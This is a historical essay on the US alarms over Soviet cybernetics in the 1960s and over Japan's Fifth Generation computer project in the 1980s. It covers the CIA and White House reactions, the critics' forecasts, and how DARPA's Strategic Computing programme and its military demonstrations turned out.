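The warning about cybernetics was much broader, since it concerned the whole Soviet economy. The historian Slava Gerovitch recounts the history in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009). In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics as a "modish pseudo-science". After Stalin's death it became respectable and then fashionable, and in October 1961 the Communist Party's new programme listed it among the sciences that would help to build communism. Its supporters wanted a national network of regional computer centres to collect economic data and manage the entire economy.

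A CIA task force led by John Ford took these plans very seriously. It reported that Soviet policymakers had adopted cybernetics on an unprecedented scale, and that the resulting rise in productivity might disrupt world markets. On 15 October 1962 Ford briefed Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, and other senior officials at the home of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. The briefing was going well until news arrived that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba.

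Even the Cuban missile crisis did not end their interest. Two days later Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, the president's special assistant. He wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. Ford argued that the communist countries had a joint programme to win the Cold War through cybernetics, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy". On 20 October Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that the Soviet commitment would bring "a tremendous advantage". He warned that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have a radically new production technology, with self-teaching computers running whole groups of industries. He concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

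This is a complete superiority warning and, unusually, it gave a date. Its claim about the Soviet level was partly true, because the Soviet Union had a national programme called cybernetics and the United States did not. But the comparison depended heavily on what the work was called. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote to a White House colleague on 1 November that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were already doing separately as operations research. He added that Soviet officials were collecting an enormous amount of economic data and that nobody had worked out how to use it well.

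Schlesinger told President Kennedy about the matter in November, and Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts. Wiesner set up a panel under the biophysicist Walter Rosenblith. Its members included Arrow and John Pierce, the future chairman of ALPAC. The panel met several times in 1963, and the study ended after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. Gerovitch cites Arrow's letter as an example of the panel's sober judgement, but Arrow wrote it almost four weeks before Kennedy asked for a study. The letter is better evidence that a well-informed economist could see through the alarm within days.

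Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, also took part in the panel's work. He later recalled that its members told Wiesner the CIA's document was "a fairy story". Simon joked that they had been too honest, because a report confirming the danger would have paid for American AI research for years. His memoir appeared almost three decades later, with the benefit of hindsight, but the panel's scepticism is more believable because its members stood to gain from the alarm.

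The warnings continued anyway. In February 1963 Wiesner received a manuscript in which George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré, predicted that a "computer-gap" and a "programmer-gap" would replace the missile gap. Wiesner thought the idea of a cybernetics gap "ridiculous in the extreme", but paid for more of Paloczi-Horvath's research. In February 1964 the CIA sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred officials, and that November Ford made his case in public. The head of the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran the translation machine, then warned that Moscow might one day impose a computerised command system on the whole world.

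In 1964, after leaving the White House, Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to see for himself and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

### Soviet laboratories and Soviet papers

Feigenbaum had given a good account of the Soviet position two years before Ford's briefing. He concluded that Soviet computer science was a little behind the West, and that its researchers understood the principles but lacked access to computers. He expected them to move ahead quickly if the government gave them priority.

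His notes show how bad the shortage was. The computing centre in Tbilisi employed 200 people and had one working computer, a slow machine called the Ural, which read punched film and printed on something like adding-machine tape. The staff said they had an automatic programming system, which would turn a more convenient notation into machine instructions, but when he asked to try it, he learned that it existed only on paper. They plainly did not believe him when he told them how much memory American commercial computers had. In Riga, the director of a new centre expected urgent physics problems to soon take up most of the computer's time, leaving little for research on intelligent machines.

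The part of the trip most relevant to Ford's warning was a day in Kiev with Victor Glushkov, a leading Soviet cyberneticist. Kiev was known for "economic cybernetics", but Glushkov's computing centre was doing no work on it, though he hoped to start soon. Feigenbaum wrote that efficient central planning by computer might be feasible fairly soon, and that Americans should watch Soviet progress. So the trajectory claim was not ridiculous in 1960, even though the work had hardly begun.

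Feigenbaum saw only part of the Soviet work because his hosts kept visiting conference delegates out of most facilities. As far as he knew, no delegate got into the Moscow institute that designed the leading Soviet computers, and one Englishman who kept trying was turned away by force.

In its 1964 report *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, which drew mainly on published Soviet papers, the CIA judged the two countries "approximately on a par" in the problems that both were studying. Soviet work on pattern recognition, machine learning and searching for solutions compared well with American work. Both the Soviet Union and the West were at a very early stage in work on planning and on machines that could form general rules from examples. The analysts admitted that AI researchers had no agreed standard for judging one another, and described AI as a "far-out" science whose potential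 nobody could yet evaluate.

That is a more favourable verdict than Feigenbaum's, perhaps because it rests on different evidence. Published papers reflected Soviet mathematicians' strength in theory but were a poor guide to whether anyone had a machine to run the theory on. The report mentions, for example, a Soviet system that was said to have misread only 2 of 35,000 typed numbers, but nobody at the CIA could test it on their own numbers. Even so, "on a par" is a much weaker claim than "we are finished", and it came from the agency where Ford worked.

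Two years later the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) reported that Soviet progress was speeding up. The number of cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled in a year. The best new computer, the BESM-6, was a considerable advance on earlier Soviet machines, but the analysts expected it would take some years to make it widely available. They also cited an American review of switching theory, the mathematics behind computer circuits, which put the Soviet Union behind overall but ahead on several problems.

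### Why the Soviet network failed

The CIA was most wrong about the national network. Gerovitch quotes a 1964 report stating that architects were designing the network's Moscow centre for a site already chosen. A 1965 report predicted that regional groups of computer centres would be connected by 1967.

The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which was supposed to develop the system, opened in 1963 in a few borrowed rooms without a computer. In 1967 it received its first computer, an unreliable machine with a small memory, and installed it in a local high school. Its first network linked that computer to a better one in Leningrad. The institute's own building was not finished until the mid-1970s. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968.

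By 1966 the CIA's analysts had become more careful. In their report, they called the network the most significant application of cybernetics that Soviet planners had discussed in 1965 and thought it might eventually include several thousand computer centres, but they judged the whole effort to be "still at an early stage". Gerovitch's charge that the CIA wildly overestimated the threat fits the earlier reports better than this one.

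The shortage of computers was only one obstacle. Automatic planning threatened the officials whose decisions it would replace, and they delayed the reform with repeated reviews and reorganisations until it stopped. Without the reform, the network had no clear purpose. The institute's economists also asked the Ministry of Defence to let civilians share the network it was building. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for and the economists got none: "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The institute gave up on its own network and went back to mathematical models.

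According to Gerovitch, the CIA's basic mistake was to confuse the enthusiasm of Soviet scientists with the policy of the Soviet government. Foreign analysts who rely on published sources can easily make this mistake, because a scientist seeking money for a computer network will describe it as important and likely to be built soon.

Schlesinger's forecast for 1970 was therefore wrong, and he could not have claimed that the warning had kept it from coming true. The main American response was a panel that met a few times and found little to fear. Nothing the panel did could have given Soviet officials a reason to block the network or kept computers from the institute in Moscow.

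### Did the scare help to create the internet?

Gerovitch suggests that the alarm over Soviet cybernetics had a large, unintended effect in the United States, turning science officials' attention to the interaction between people and machines just as money for computing research began to flow. From 1963 ARPA, the Pentagon research agency founded after Sputnik, spent heavily on AI and on computers that many people could use at once. Its computing office later built the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet.

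His evidence is mostly personal connections. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office, had attended Norbert Wiener's discussions of cybernetics after the war. He had worked closely with Rosenblith and another member of the White House panel, and while at ARPA he spent part of his time working for Wiesner.

The dates give the case little support. Licklider had described a network of computerised "thinking centers" in a 1960 article, two years before Ford's briefing. He started at ARPA in October 1962, the same month as the briefing, so the agency must have recruited him earlier. His friendships with the panel's members went back to their time at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and would have existed without any scare.

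Gerovitch cites no memo or budget request in which ARPA used Soviet cybernetics to justify its spending on computing. Licklider recalled arguing from American military needs when he told Pentagon officials that commanders needed computers they could interact with, and that it was ridiculous to run command systems on machines that processed jobs in batches. The ARPANET had the modest aim of letting research groups share their computers.

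ARPA kept paying after the White House panel dismissed the threat from Soviet cybernetics, which also suggests that fear of it was not driving the spending. Such fear should have helped American cybernetics too, but the field did badly, partly because the scare had given the word communist associations. Heinz von Foerster, a leading American cyberneticist, remembered that officials "wanted to chase out cybernetics as fast as they could".

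The scare may still have made a few people in Wiesner's office more willing to listen to Licklider, and a letter confirming this could yet turn up in an archive. On present evidence, there is a much stronger case that Sputnik contributed to the internet, since without it there might have been no ARPA for Licklider to join.

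## Japan's Fifth Generation plan and the alarm it raised, 1981–1983

Edward Feigenbaum, who had seen in 1960 how few computers Soviet researchers had, was in Tokyo in October 1981 as an invited lecturer at an international conference, where the organisers announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. By then he was a Stanford professor and a leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists to a narrow task such as diagnosis. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that the Japanese project could end American leadership in computing.

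### What Japan announced

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had asked for the plan, and a committee began work on it in 1979 at the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by the government and industry. The committee's members came from universities, national laboratories and the big computer makers, along with a banker and a shipbuilder. They held well over a hundred meetings, according to a history by one member, Koichi Furukawa, reproduced in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993).

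The first four generations of computers had differed mainly in their parts, from vacuum tubes to chips with very large numbers of circuits, but the fifth was meant to have new abilities. People would talk to it in ordinary language or show it pictures, and it would learn and draw conclusions from stored knowledge. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) describes machines that would raise productivity in farming, fishing and services, help save energy, support an ageing population and translate between languages. The committee expected them to be in wide use in the 1990s.

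Most of these aims were too vague to test, but the plan also called for the project to end with a prototype that had about 1,000 processors and made between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). A logical inference is roughly one use of a rule to get from a question to an answer. The first three years were for basic technology, the next four for subsystems and the last three for the complete prototype.

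The target was very ambitious. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a 1984 survey by Brian Gaines, gives a speed of 30,000 LIPS for the project's first machine, which had a single processor. Good software on a large American computer already ran at about that speed. A thousand of the single-processor machines, working together with no loss of speed, would have reached only 30 million LIPS. Even then, each processor in the final prototype had to be between 3 and 33 times faster than the first machine.

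Funding for the plan was less certain than foreign readers might have thought. *The fifth generation* (1984), a magazine extract from Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, reported that the government had announced seed money of about $450 million over the decade and expected industry to match or perhaps double it. But MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. The first three-year stage received about 8 billion yen (roughly $33 million at the exchange rates of the time), less than a tenth of the announced sum.

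MITI was also funding a separate project to build a supercomputer for conventional scientific calculations. Gaines complained that much of the press treated the two projects as one. The supercomputer would compete directly with existing American machines, whereas the Fifth Generation project aimed to build a kind of computer that hardly anyone yet sold.

### Original research, and who would get it

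The planners wanted to show that Japan could do original research. JIPDEC wrote that Japan no longer needed to chase more developed countries and should set "goals of leadership and creativity". Furukawa says that earlier national computer projects had aimed to catch up, and that officials now wanted to contribute to world science and accept the risks of doing so. In 1983, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote that the project would raise Japan's prestige and refute accusations that the country only exploited imported knowledge (quoted in Shapiro 1992).

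The planners promised to share the results. The institute that ran the project held open conferences in English, published a journal in English and welcomed foreign scientists. This openness fits poorly with the idea of a secret bid to dominate computing. But JIPDEC also hoped that the technology would give Japan "bargaining power", and sharing results could easily conflict with seeking commercial advantage. At the Tokyo conference, the French mathematician J.-L. Lions asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would receive all the results, and what would happen once the research came close to industrial products (minutes in JIPDEC 1982).

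Japan's original project was also based on foreign ideas. Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London had invented its programming method, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed some of the ideas for its hardware. Some Japanese university scientists thought the project still relied too much on Western ideas.

### A program made of facts and rules

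The method was logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. Prolog is the best-known logic programming language. The example below adapts one from *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (Kowalski, 1982). Kowalski had been teaching a simplified version of Prolog to children from the age of ten.

```
tyre part-of wheel
wheel part-of bicycle
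x inside z if x part-of y and y part-of z
```

The first two lines are facts and the third is a rule, in which x, y and z can stand for anything. Suppose a user asks which things are inside a bicycle. The computer puts "bicycle" in place of z and then has two smaller problems to solve: find an x that is part of some y, and check that this y is part of a bicycle. It tries the first fact, so x is the tyre and y is the wheel. The second fact confirms that a wheel is part of a bicycle, so "tyre" is an answer. The computer then tries the second fact, with x as the wheel and y as the bicycle. Nothing in the program makes a bicycle part of a bicycle, so this fails, and "tyre" is the only answer.

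A conventional program lists instructions for a machine to carry out in order, which makes it hard to divide among many processors. The three lines above don't specify an order, so one processor could start from the first fact while another starts from the second. Kowalski calls this or-parallelism, and it is easier to build than and-parallelism, in which different processors work on the conditions of a single rule. And-parallelism is simple if the conditions share no variables, but here both contain y, so the processor checking the second condition needs the values found by the first. One solution is for the first processor to pass each value of y to the second as it finds it.

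Some early evidence suggested that the idea could work. H. Aida and Tohru Moto-oka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the planning committee, had already built a small or-parallel machine from 24 cheap microprocessors, 8 of which handled only communication. This showed that parallel logic programming was possible with 16 processors doing the computation, but a machine with 1,000 would have far more communication to manage.

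Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the committee's work on theory, argued for the choice on the broader ground that logic programming brought together trends in software engineering, databases, computer design and AI. The same notation could hold a company's records, a specialist's rules and a grammar. One of Kowalski's examples is the rule that a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase is a sentence if the two agree in number. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) called logic programming extremely well suited to natural language. Even Kowalski, who had helped to invent logic programming, thought the extent of the project's commitment to it was perhaps the project's most surprising feature.

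Kowalski also described two weaknesses that more speed would not fix. The first was that a careless rule could send Prolog into an endless loop. With one natural way of writing the bicycle rules, it found two correct answers and then ran forever without printing the third. The second, which matters more for a machine meant to reason about the world, was that Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false. If a user asks the program above whether a pedal is part of a bicycle, it answers no. Kowalski called this assumption "extremely dangerous". Even a machine that made a billion inferences per second would give the same wrong answer until someone added the missing fact.

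### Forty engineers in one room

The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo on 14 April 1982 to run the project, with Fuchi as its director. He had about 40 researchers, all under 35, most of them on loan for three years from eight electronics companies. Two national laboratories also sent people.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited that August. They found the researchers at long tables in one room, with a couple of Apple II home computers, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. They wrote that most American computer science graduate students would have scorned this setup. Fuchi impressed them greatly. When his hardware team offered to build the first prototype in two years, he lost his temper and demanded it in eighteen months, telling them to relax their quality checks if necessary.

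The visitors also heard that some companies expected the project to embarrass Japan internationally and had lent engineers only under pressure from MITI. A few of those engineers shared their employers' view, and within two months some colleagues had asked Fuchi to deal with them. Western readers could therefore learn from the book raising the alarm that people who knew the Japanese computer industry well were sceptical too.

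### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's three claims

*The Fifth Generation* warned that Japan could overtake the United States, not that it already had. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote that the United States had pioneered the technology and had led in computing for decades. Their warning contained three claims that readers can test separately.

| Claim | By when | What would count in its favour |
|---|---|---|
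| Japan will largely meet its goals | early 1990s | A 1,000-processor machine running at 100 million LIPS or more, and computers that converse, translate and reason |
| Knowledge engineering will dominate computing | the 1990s | Most important new systems reason with knowledge gathered from specialists |
| The United States will fall behind without a coordinated effort | about the mid-1990s | Japan leads in computing, and American companies and universities acting separately could not have prevented it |

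The first claim combines an engineering target with a scientific hope, and Japan could achieve one without the other. The second could come true even if Japan failed, since Americans had developed most of the early expert systems. The third is conditional, and a large American response to the warning could prevent the outcome it described.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck also wrote that even partial success would put Japan far ahead in the world's information business. If so, the first claim could largely fail and the third could still come true, but they did not say how little success would be enough. They were more dramatic about the consequences, writing that the country with the best knowledge technology would have an "unequivocal advantage" in economics and war, and that Japan might have it by the middle of the next decade.

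Feigenbaum and McCorduck's evidence was mostly about Japan's intentions and character. They cited the plan, Fuchi's determination, Japanese schoolchildren's results in mathematics and the country's high newspaper circulation. ICOT had no new machine to try in August 1982 because its engineers had only just begun, so Feigenbaum's confidence depended on his judgement of the people and the technology they had chosen.

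Feigenbaum was well placed to judge expert systems, but he also had a stake in them. He had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, and a national programme in knowledge engineering would have helped both his business and his field. His forecast may still have been sincere, since he had spent years on the idea that knowledge mattered more than general reasoning methods, and the Japanese government now seemed to agree with him.

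### Why so many people believed it

Japan had recently taken the lead in car production and come to dominate consumer electronics, industries where Westerners had thought themselves secure, and its companies were rapidly gaining on American makers of memory chips. Gaines wrote that Japan's record in cars and semiconductors made its high-technology plans credible. He remembered the announcement as a shock, partly because Japan had made AI the centre of a national project while many people in the West still thought AI had been oversold.

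The computer designer Gordon Bell (1985), in *Microelectronic Competitiveness*, dated the "deep and continuing concern" about American competitiveness in computers and chips to the October 1981 announcement. He also gave evidence that the Japanese could do more than copy. Over six meetings of a leading chip design conference, Japan's share of the papers rose from 29% to 45%, while North America's fell from 65% to 37%. Bell had worked on speech recognition at MIT about 25 years earlier but left after a year because he thought the problem would take 20 years to solve. Two Japanese visitors to his laboratory stayed in the field, and a Japanese company later sold one of the first speech recognisers.

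Many Western computer scientists welcomed the warning. Gaines observed that foreign competition was a more compelling argument for AI research than any its supporters had found. Expert systems were also beginning to earn money, so AI seemed more practical than it had a decade earlier. American industrial productivity was stagnant, so people were receptive to the idea that Japan had a better way of organising research.

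Japan's industrial record made the plan credible, but it was better evidence that Japan could build a parallel computer than that it could make a machine understand ordinary conversation. Japanese companies had succeeded in cars and memory chips by making known products cheaper and more reliable. Building a parallel computer was similar in some ways, since engineers knew roughly what they were trying to make. But nobody knew how to make a machine understand conversation, and success in manufacturing was little help in predicting how soon someone would find out.

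### McCarthy's rival forecast

In a 1983 review of the book, John McCarthy, the Stanford professor who had given artificial intelligence its name, called building parallel machines for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would succeed. He was much less hopeful about the goal of moving most computing to the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years. The planners had not said how intelligent the machines should be or exactly what they would do, and some of the goals needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

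McCarthy's own field was common sense in computer programs, meaning everyday knowledge such as the fact that a bicycle has pedals. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on it and was told that no one was. He thought it a poor subject for engineers on three-year loans from computer companies. He therefore saw little reason to expect ICOT to reach this part of its goals on time.

McCarthy's forecast was more useful than a general prediction of success or failure because he identified which part would work and which would not. He had an interest of his own, since he wanted more money for basic research like his, but he had also seen that an essential piece of work was missing. That gap was better evidence about the project's prospects than its budget or its director's enthusiasm.

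McCarthy agreed that knowledge engineering would become more important. He objected to the suggestion that only one country's computer industry could survive, and joked that an American team of 40 that reflected what American universities produced would have 20 engineers and 20 lawyers. He also thought a single government plan could do harm. The Apollo moon programme had worked because its managers could see from the start what they needed and cut everything else. In AI nobody could tell which research would matter, so McCarthy wanted researchers to propose their own projects and compete for money. He welcomed MCC, a new research consortium of American companies, because it gave new ideas a source of support besides the government.

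Readers disagreed about what Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted. McCarthy thought they were properly cautious about what form an American project should take. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote in his October 1983 review of the book in The New York Review of Books that they wanted a project on the scale of the moon landing. Both readings could be right, since a government can spend as much as Apollo cost without copying how it was managed. In the magazine extract, Feigenbaum and McCorduck asked only that the country begin at once, with whatever plan it chose.

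### Two other predictions

Weizenbaum's forecast was close to McCarthy's on the science but went further in comparing Japan with America. He expected Japan to build "some remarkable hardware" in the coming decade, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He thought the prospects of full success were very dim if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings. He reminded readers that in 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had already announced machines that could think, learn and create. Some of his pessimism may have come from his long-standing criticism of AI and his dislike of the world the book described, but his prediction about hardware is specific enough to check.

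Bell was more worried than either reviewer, but his concern was manufacturing. In a talk in March 1985 he predicted that America and other countries would supply the first ideas for the Fifth Generation, "whatever it is", and that Japan would deliver the products and take most of the market. That could happen even if nobody ever solved the problem of common sense. His conclusion about policy was also very different from Feigenbaum's. He compared scientific knowledge to gold that anyone can pick up, and feared that more American research funding would draw people away from engineering and factories. If he was right, a large American AI programme could make the commercial problem worse.

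The book's case for such a programme also rested heavily on military uses. Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted a Pentagon official who said that the department would pay for an American Fifth Generation project if someone could think of a good defence application. They insisted that there were other compelling reasons, but Weizenbaum complained that he could not find any in the next forty pages. They also argued that the United States must not lose the technology to Japan, which they said had a casual attitude to secrecy. ICOT offered its openness as a contribution to world science, but they treated it as a reason for the Pentagon to get the technology first.

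## The American response: Strategic Computing and MCC

DARPA began planning an American programme before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their warning. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, took the idea to its director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, at about the time of the Tokyo conference. It became Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. In the same period, American companies set up the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), the consortium McCarthy had welcomed. Promoters of both said America needed them because of Japan.

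### Three drafts and two rivals

Kahn had wanted more money for computing research since he took over the office in 1979. DARPA had cut its support in the mid-1970s, and he had already won some of it back. He thought chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that universities had more talent than the government was paying for. Roland bases this account on internal documents and interviews. DARPA commissioned the history he was writing but stopped funding it before it was finished.

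In September 1982 Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, on top of what DARPA already spent on computing. He justified the amount by citing competition from Japan. He argued that Japan had overtaken American makers of memory chips within a decade and now planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

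The May 1983 draft presented the Soviet Union as the rival. Cooper had asked for a stronger military case, so Kahn added a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned submarine, though he still described the work as "a fifth generation activity". The executive summary of DARPA's published plan, dated October 1983, names neither Japan nor the Soviet Union. It argues that American forces rely on computers to hold out against larger enemies, and that existing computers cannot adapt when an enemy does something unexpected.

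The research plan changed much less between versions than the rival did. All three versions proposed better chips, computers with many processors working in parallel, and AI programs to run on them. This suggests that Kahn wanted to do the research anyway, and that he and Cooper chose the threat to suit their readers.

### What DARPA's leaders saw in Japan

Cooper came back from Japan thinking that the country was far behind. Roland writes that Kahn and others who visited the Fifth Generation project agreed, and were sure that it had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper thought the project came mainly from Japan's need for machine translation and was no great threat to America. But he still used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress, and he later said he had made the trip to gather material for that argument.

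Cooper gave this account in a May 1994 interview, after the Japanese project had ended, and he may have remembered being more skeptical of it than he was. But the account reflects rather badly on him, which makes it more believable, and Roland also cites interviews with Kahn and Stephen Squires, another DARPA manager, as evidence of the low opinion of Japan. Kahn's own proposal fits less well, since it took Japanese ambitions seriously. He may have written it before he saw the Japanese laboratories, or he may have thought Japan was behind but would catch up if it outspent America.

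Some of the alarm was sincere. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and Cooper's boss, was worried about the Fifth Generation project, and so was Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory. Dertouzos feared that Japan would turn American research into products before American companies did, which could happen even if Japanese science was well behind.

### Congress asks for more

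In April 1983 Cooper asked Congress for $50 million to start the programme. Anthony Battista, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA and the Reagan administration seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He said Japan was already invading the American chip industry and computers would be next: "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry." He recommended giving DARPA "a substantially higher" sum than it had requested, so Cooper had little incentive to tell him that Japan was behind.

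Feigenbaum testified to the House science committee two months later. He said that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and recommended DARPA, which he compared to MITI, as one of the institutions that could respond to Japan. DARPA had funded his research for years. Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating, but Congress took him seriously.

Roland traces much of the alarm in Congress to Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book. It can't have been the only source, because Battista was arguing from the examples of cars and chips, where Americans had already lost sales. The book gave people worried about those industries a reason to worry about AI too.

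Congress approved the programme in the defence appropriations act that Reagan signed on 8 December 1983. Cooper had learned from earlier private talks with members of Congress that a request for hundreds of millions of dollars needed to promise a clear practical result, so he had made Kahn propose specific military machines. As a result, members who feared losing the computer market to Japan voted for a robot scout, a cockpit assistant and a system for planning naval battles, although it was not obvious how these would help American companies sell computers, even if all three worked perfectly.

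### How much depended on Japan

DARPA would probably have expanded its computing research even without warnings about Japan. Kahn was already getting his budget restored, and DeLauer had told Cooper that Reagan planned to double defence spending in five years. One of the most successful parts of Strategic Computing, a service called MOSIS, also predated the alarm. Kahn had launched it in 1979, and it let researchers send chip designs over a network and get working chips back. Strategic Computing gave it more money.

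Paul Losleben, a DARPA programme manager, disagreed with what he called the party line and said that Strategic Computing would never have happened without the Fifth Generation project. Roland attributes the programme to a combination of DARPA's belief that the technology was ready, Reagan's military build-up, the Japanese announcement, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper. He considers it futile to guess what would have happened if one of these had been missing.

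The evidence still allows a rough guess. Losleben may well be right about a separate, named programme with a plan to spend about $600 million over five years. Japan made Congress more willing to fund such a programme, and the clearest sign is Battista's offer of extra money. But Japan had little influence on Kahn's research agenda, and at least some of the work would have gone ahead under DARPA's ordinary budget.

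The response was also large compared with the project that prompted it. Strategic Computing spent $49 million in its first year, and DARPA planned to spend $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third. The Fifth Generation project received about $33 million for its first three years.

The alarm protected Strategic Computing's budget only briefly. Efforts to reduce the federal deficit cut into it in 1986 and 1987. Reagan protected the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles, so programmes such as Strategic Computing took more than their share of the cuts.

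### The pyramid

Kahn drew Strategic Computing as a pyramid. Its base was shared infrastructure, made up of networks, research computers and chip-making services. Above that came microelectronics, then new computer designs, then AI abilities such as vision, speech, understanding language and reasoning like a human expert. The three military applications, one for each service, were just below the overall goal of "a broad base of machine intelligence technology".

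Kahn and Cooper disagreed about what would drive progress through the layers. Kahn expected better chips to lead to better computers and then to better AI, and he thought nobody could schedule discoveries. He compared asking researchers to describe their results in advance to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find. Cooper wanted to set deadlines for producing machines, so that work on a robot vehicle, for example, would force researchers to improve computer vision. DARPA's plan included both Kahn's layers and Cooper's timetable.

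The timetable required engineers to design the military machines before the research needed for them existed. DARPA made this worse by the order in which it signed contracts. In August 1984 it hired Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, to build the robot vehicle, which had its first public test in May 1985. Two of the groups researching vision for the vehicle got their contracts only in August 1985, and three more only in 1986.

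### The three demonstrations

| Application | Target in the 1983 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle (Army) | A scouting trip of 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Followed roads slowly under test conditions; DARPA cancelled it |
| Pilot's Associate (Air Force) | An assistant that helps with flying, tactics and planning during combat | Some useful parts; cancelled before the whole system was ready |
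| Battle management (Navy) | A system with about 20,000 rules that assesses forces, plans strikes and explains its reasoning | Two expert systems that the Navy used for planning and analysis |

The land vehicle was the showpiece. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need to execute at least 10 billion instructions a second, while existing computers could execute 30 to 40 million. Its expert system would need about 6,500 rules and have to make 7,000 rule applications a second. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and made between 50 and 100 applications a second.

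In its first test, near Denver in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of fairly straight paved road in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 km/h. It steered by camera for 870 metres and relied on stored data for the rest, which the rules allowed. DARPA said the vehicle was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. In November 1985 it passed a harder test that included a sharp curve and a turn at a junction, with a target speed of up to 10 km/h on straight sections.

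Seeing the road was much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and mud tracked onto the road interfered with the vehicle's vision, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the surface. One road-finding program assumed that the ground was flat, while another coped with hills but failed on curves. Martin's engineers were so busy preparing for demonstrations that they chose safe methods and had little time to try the experimental software that the vehicle was supposed to test. One of the vision groups, at Carnegie Mellon University, eventually built its own vehicles and kept working on them after DARPA cancelled Martin's.

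The Navy's project went better, partly because it did not need computer vision. Its developers worked in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, using the same data that reached the commanders, and naval officers tried each version and reported problems. DARPA later funded DART, a program that planned the movement of military supplies. Roland repeats a claim that DART's help in the 1991 Gulf War was worth everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. He gives no calculation, so the claim is better evidence of how highly DART's users rated it than of the return on the money.

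### Fast machines instead of intelligent ones

Progress in AI was uneven. Programs for recognising speech and understanding written language met or beat the plan's targets, and by the end DARPA had systems that could follow continuous speech from any speaker with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Computer vision was the greatest disappointment. DARPA had also planned a general expert system that engineers could adapt to any task, with 30,000 rules and the speed to apply 12,000 a second, but it never got one. It had hired Feigenbaum's two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, for this work. The mathematician Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, ended their contracts.

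Feigenbaum later conceded that the first expert systems were narrow, brittle and isolated, which counts against his forecast that knowledge engineering would dominate computing in the 1990s. The programs were useful for particular jobs, but engineers had to build each one separately, and each contained only knowledge of its own subject.

Two experienced engineers, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, had doubted the plan early on. Brooks had led the software work for one of IBM's most important computers, and Everett ran MITRE, a research organisation that worked on air defence. Both sat on a panel that reviewed the military uses of the new computers for the Pentagon. Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than faster computers. Brooks thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable", and recommended building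 on the small, powerful computers that companies were already developing for the market. The panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the programme.

Brooks had picked the more important technology. The IBM personal computer had gone on sale in 1981, and most of DARPA's computer scientists had a low opinion of such machines. Companies competing in that market later spent far more on research than Strategic Computing did.

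DARPA had more success with parallel computers. It paid for much of the development of the Connection Machine, built by the start-up Thinking Machines, and of a series of computers from Intel. In 1991 the two companies set successive speed records of 5.2 billion and 8.6 billion calculations a second. Squires, who had run the computer design work from early on, aimed to reach a trillion operations a second.

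But the new machines were very hard to program, and most of the reasoning AI researchers wanted to do ran one step at a time, so it was hard to divide among thousands of processors. The machines were better suited to large scientific calculations. In June 1983 Cooper had told Congress that the armed forces had little use for supercomputers that only crunched numbers, and that Strategic Computing would build machines for reasoning. By the early 1990s its managers were mostly building machines for numerical calculation, under the name "high performance computing".

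DARPA let the original Strategic Computing programme fade away. In 1991 it put AI software and computer hardware in separate offices, abandoning the idea of developing all the layers together. The programme ended on 30 June 1993, and according to Roland only the accountants noticed. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

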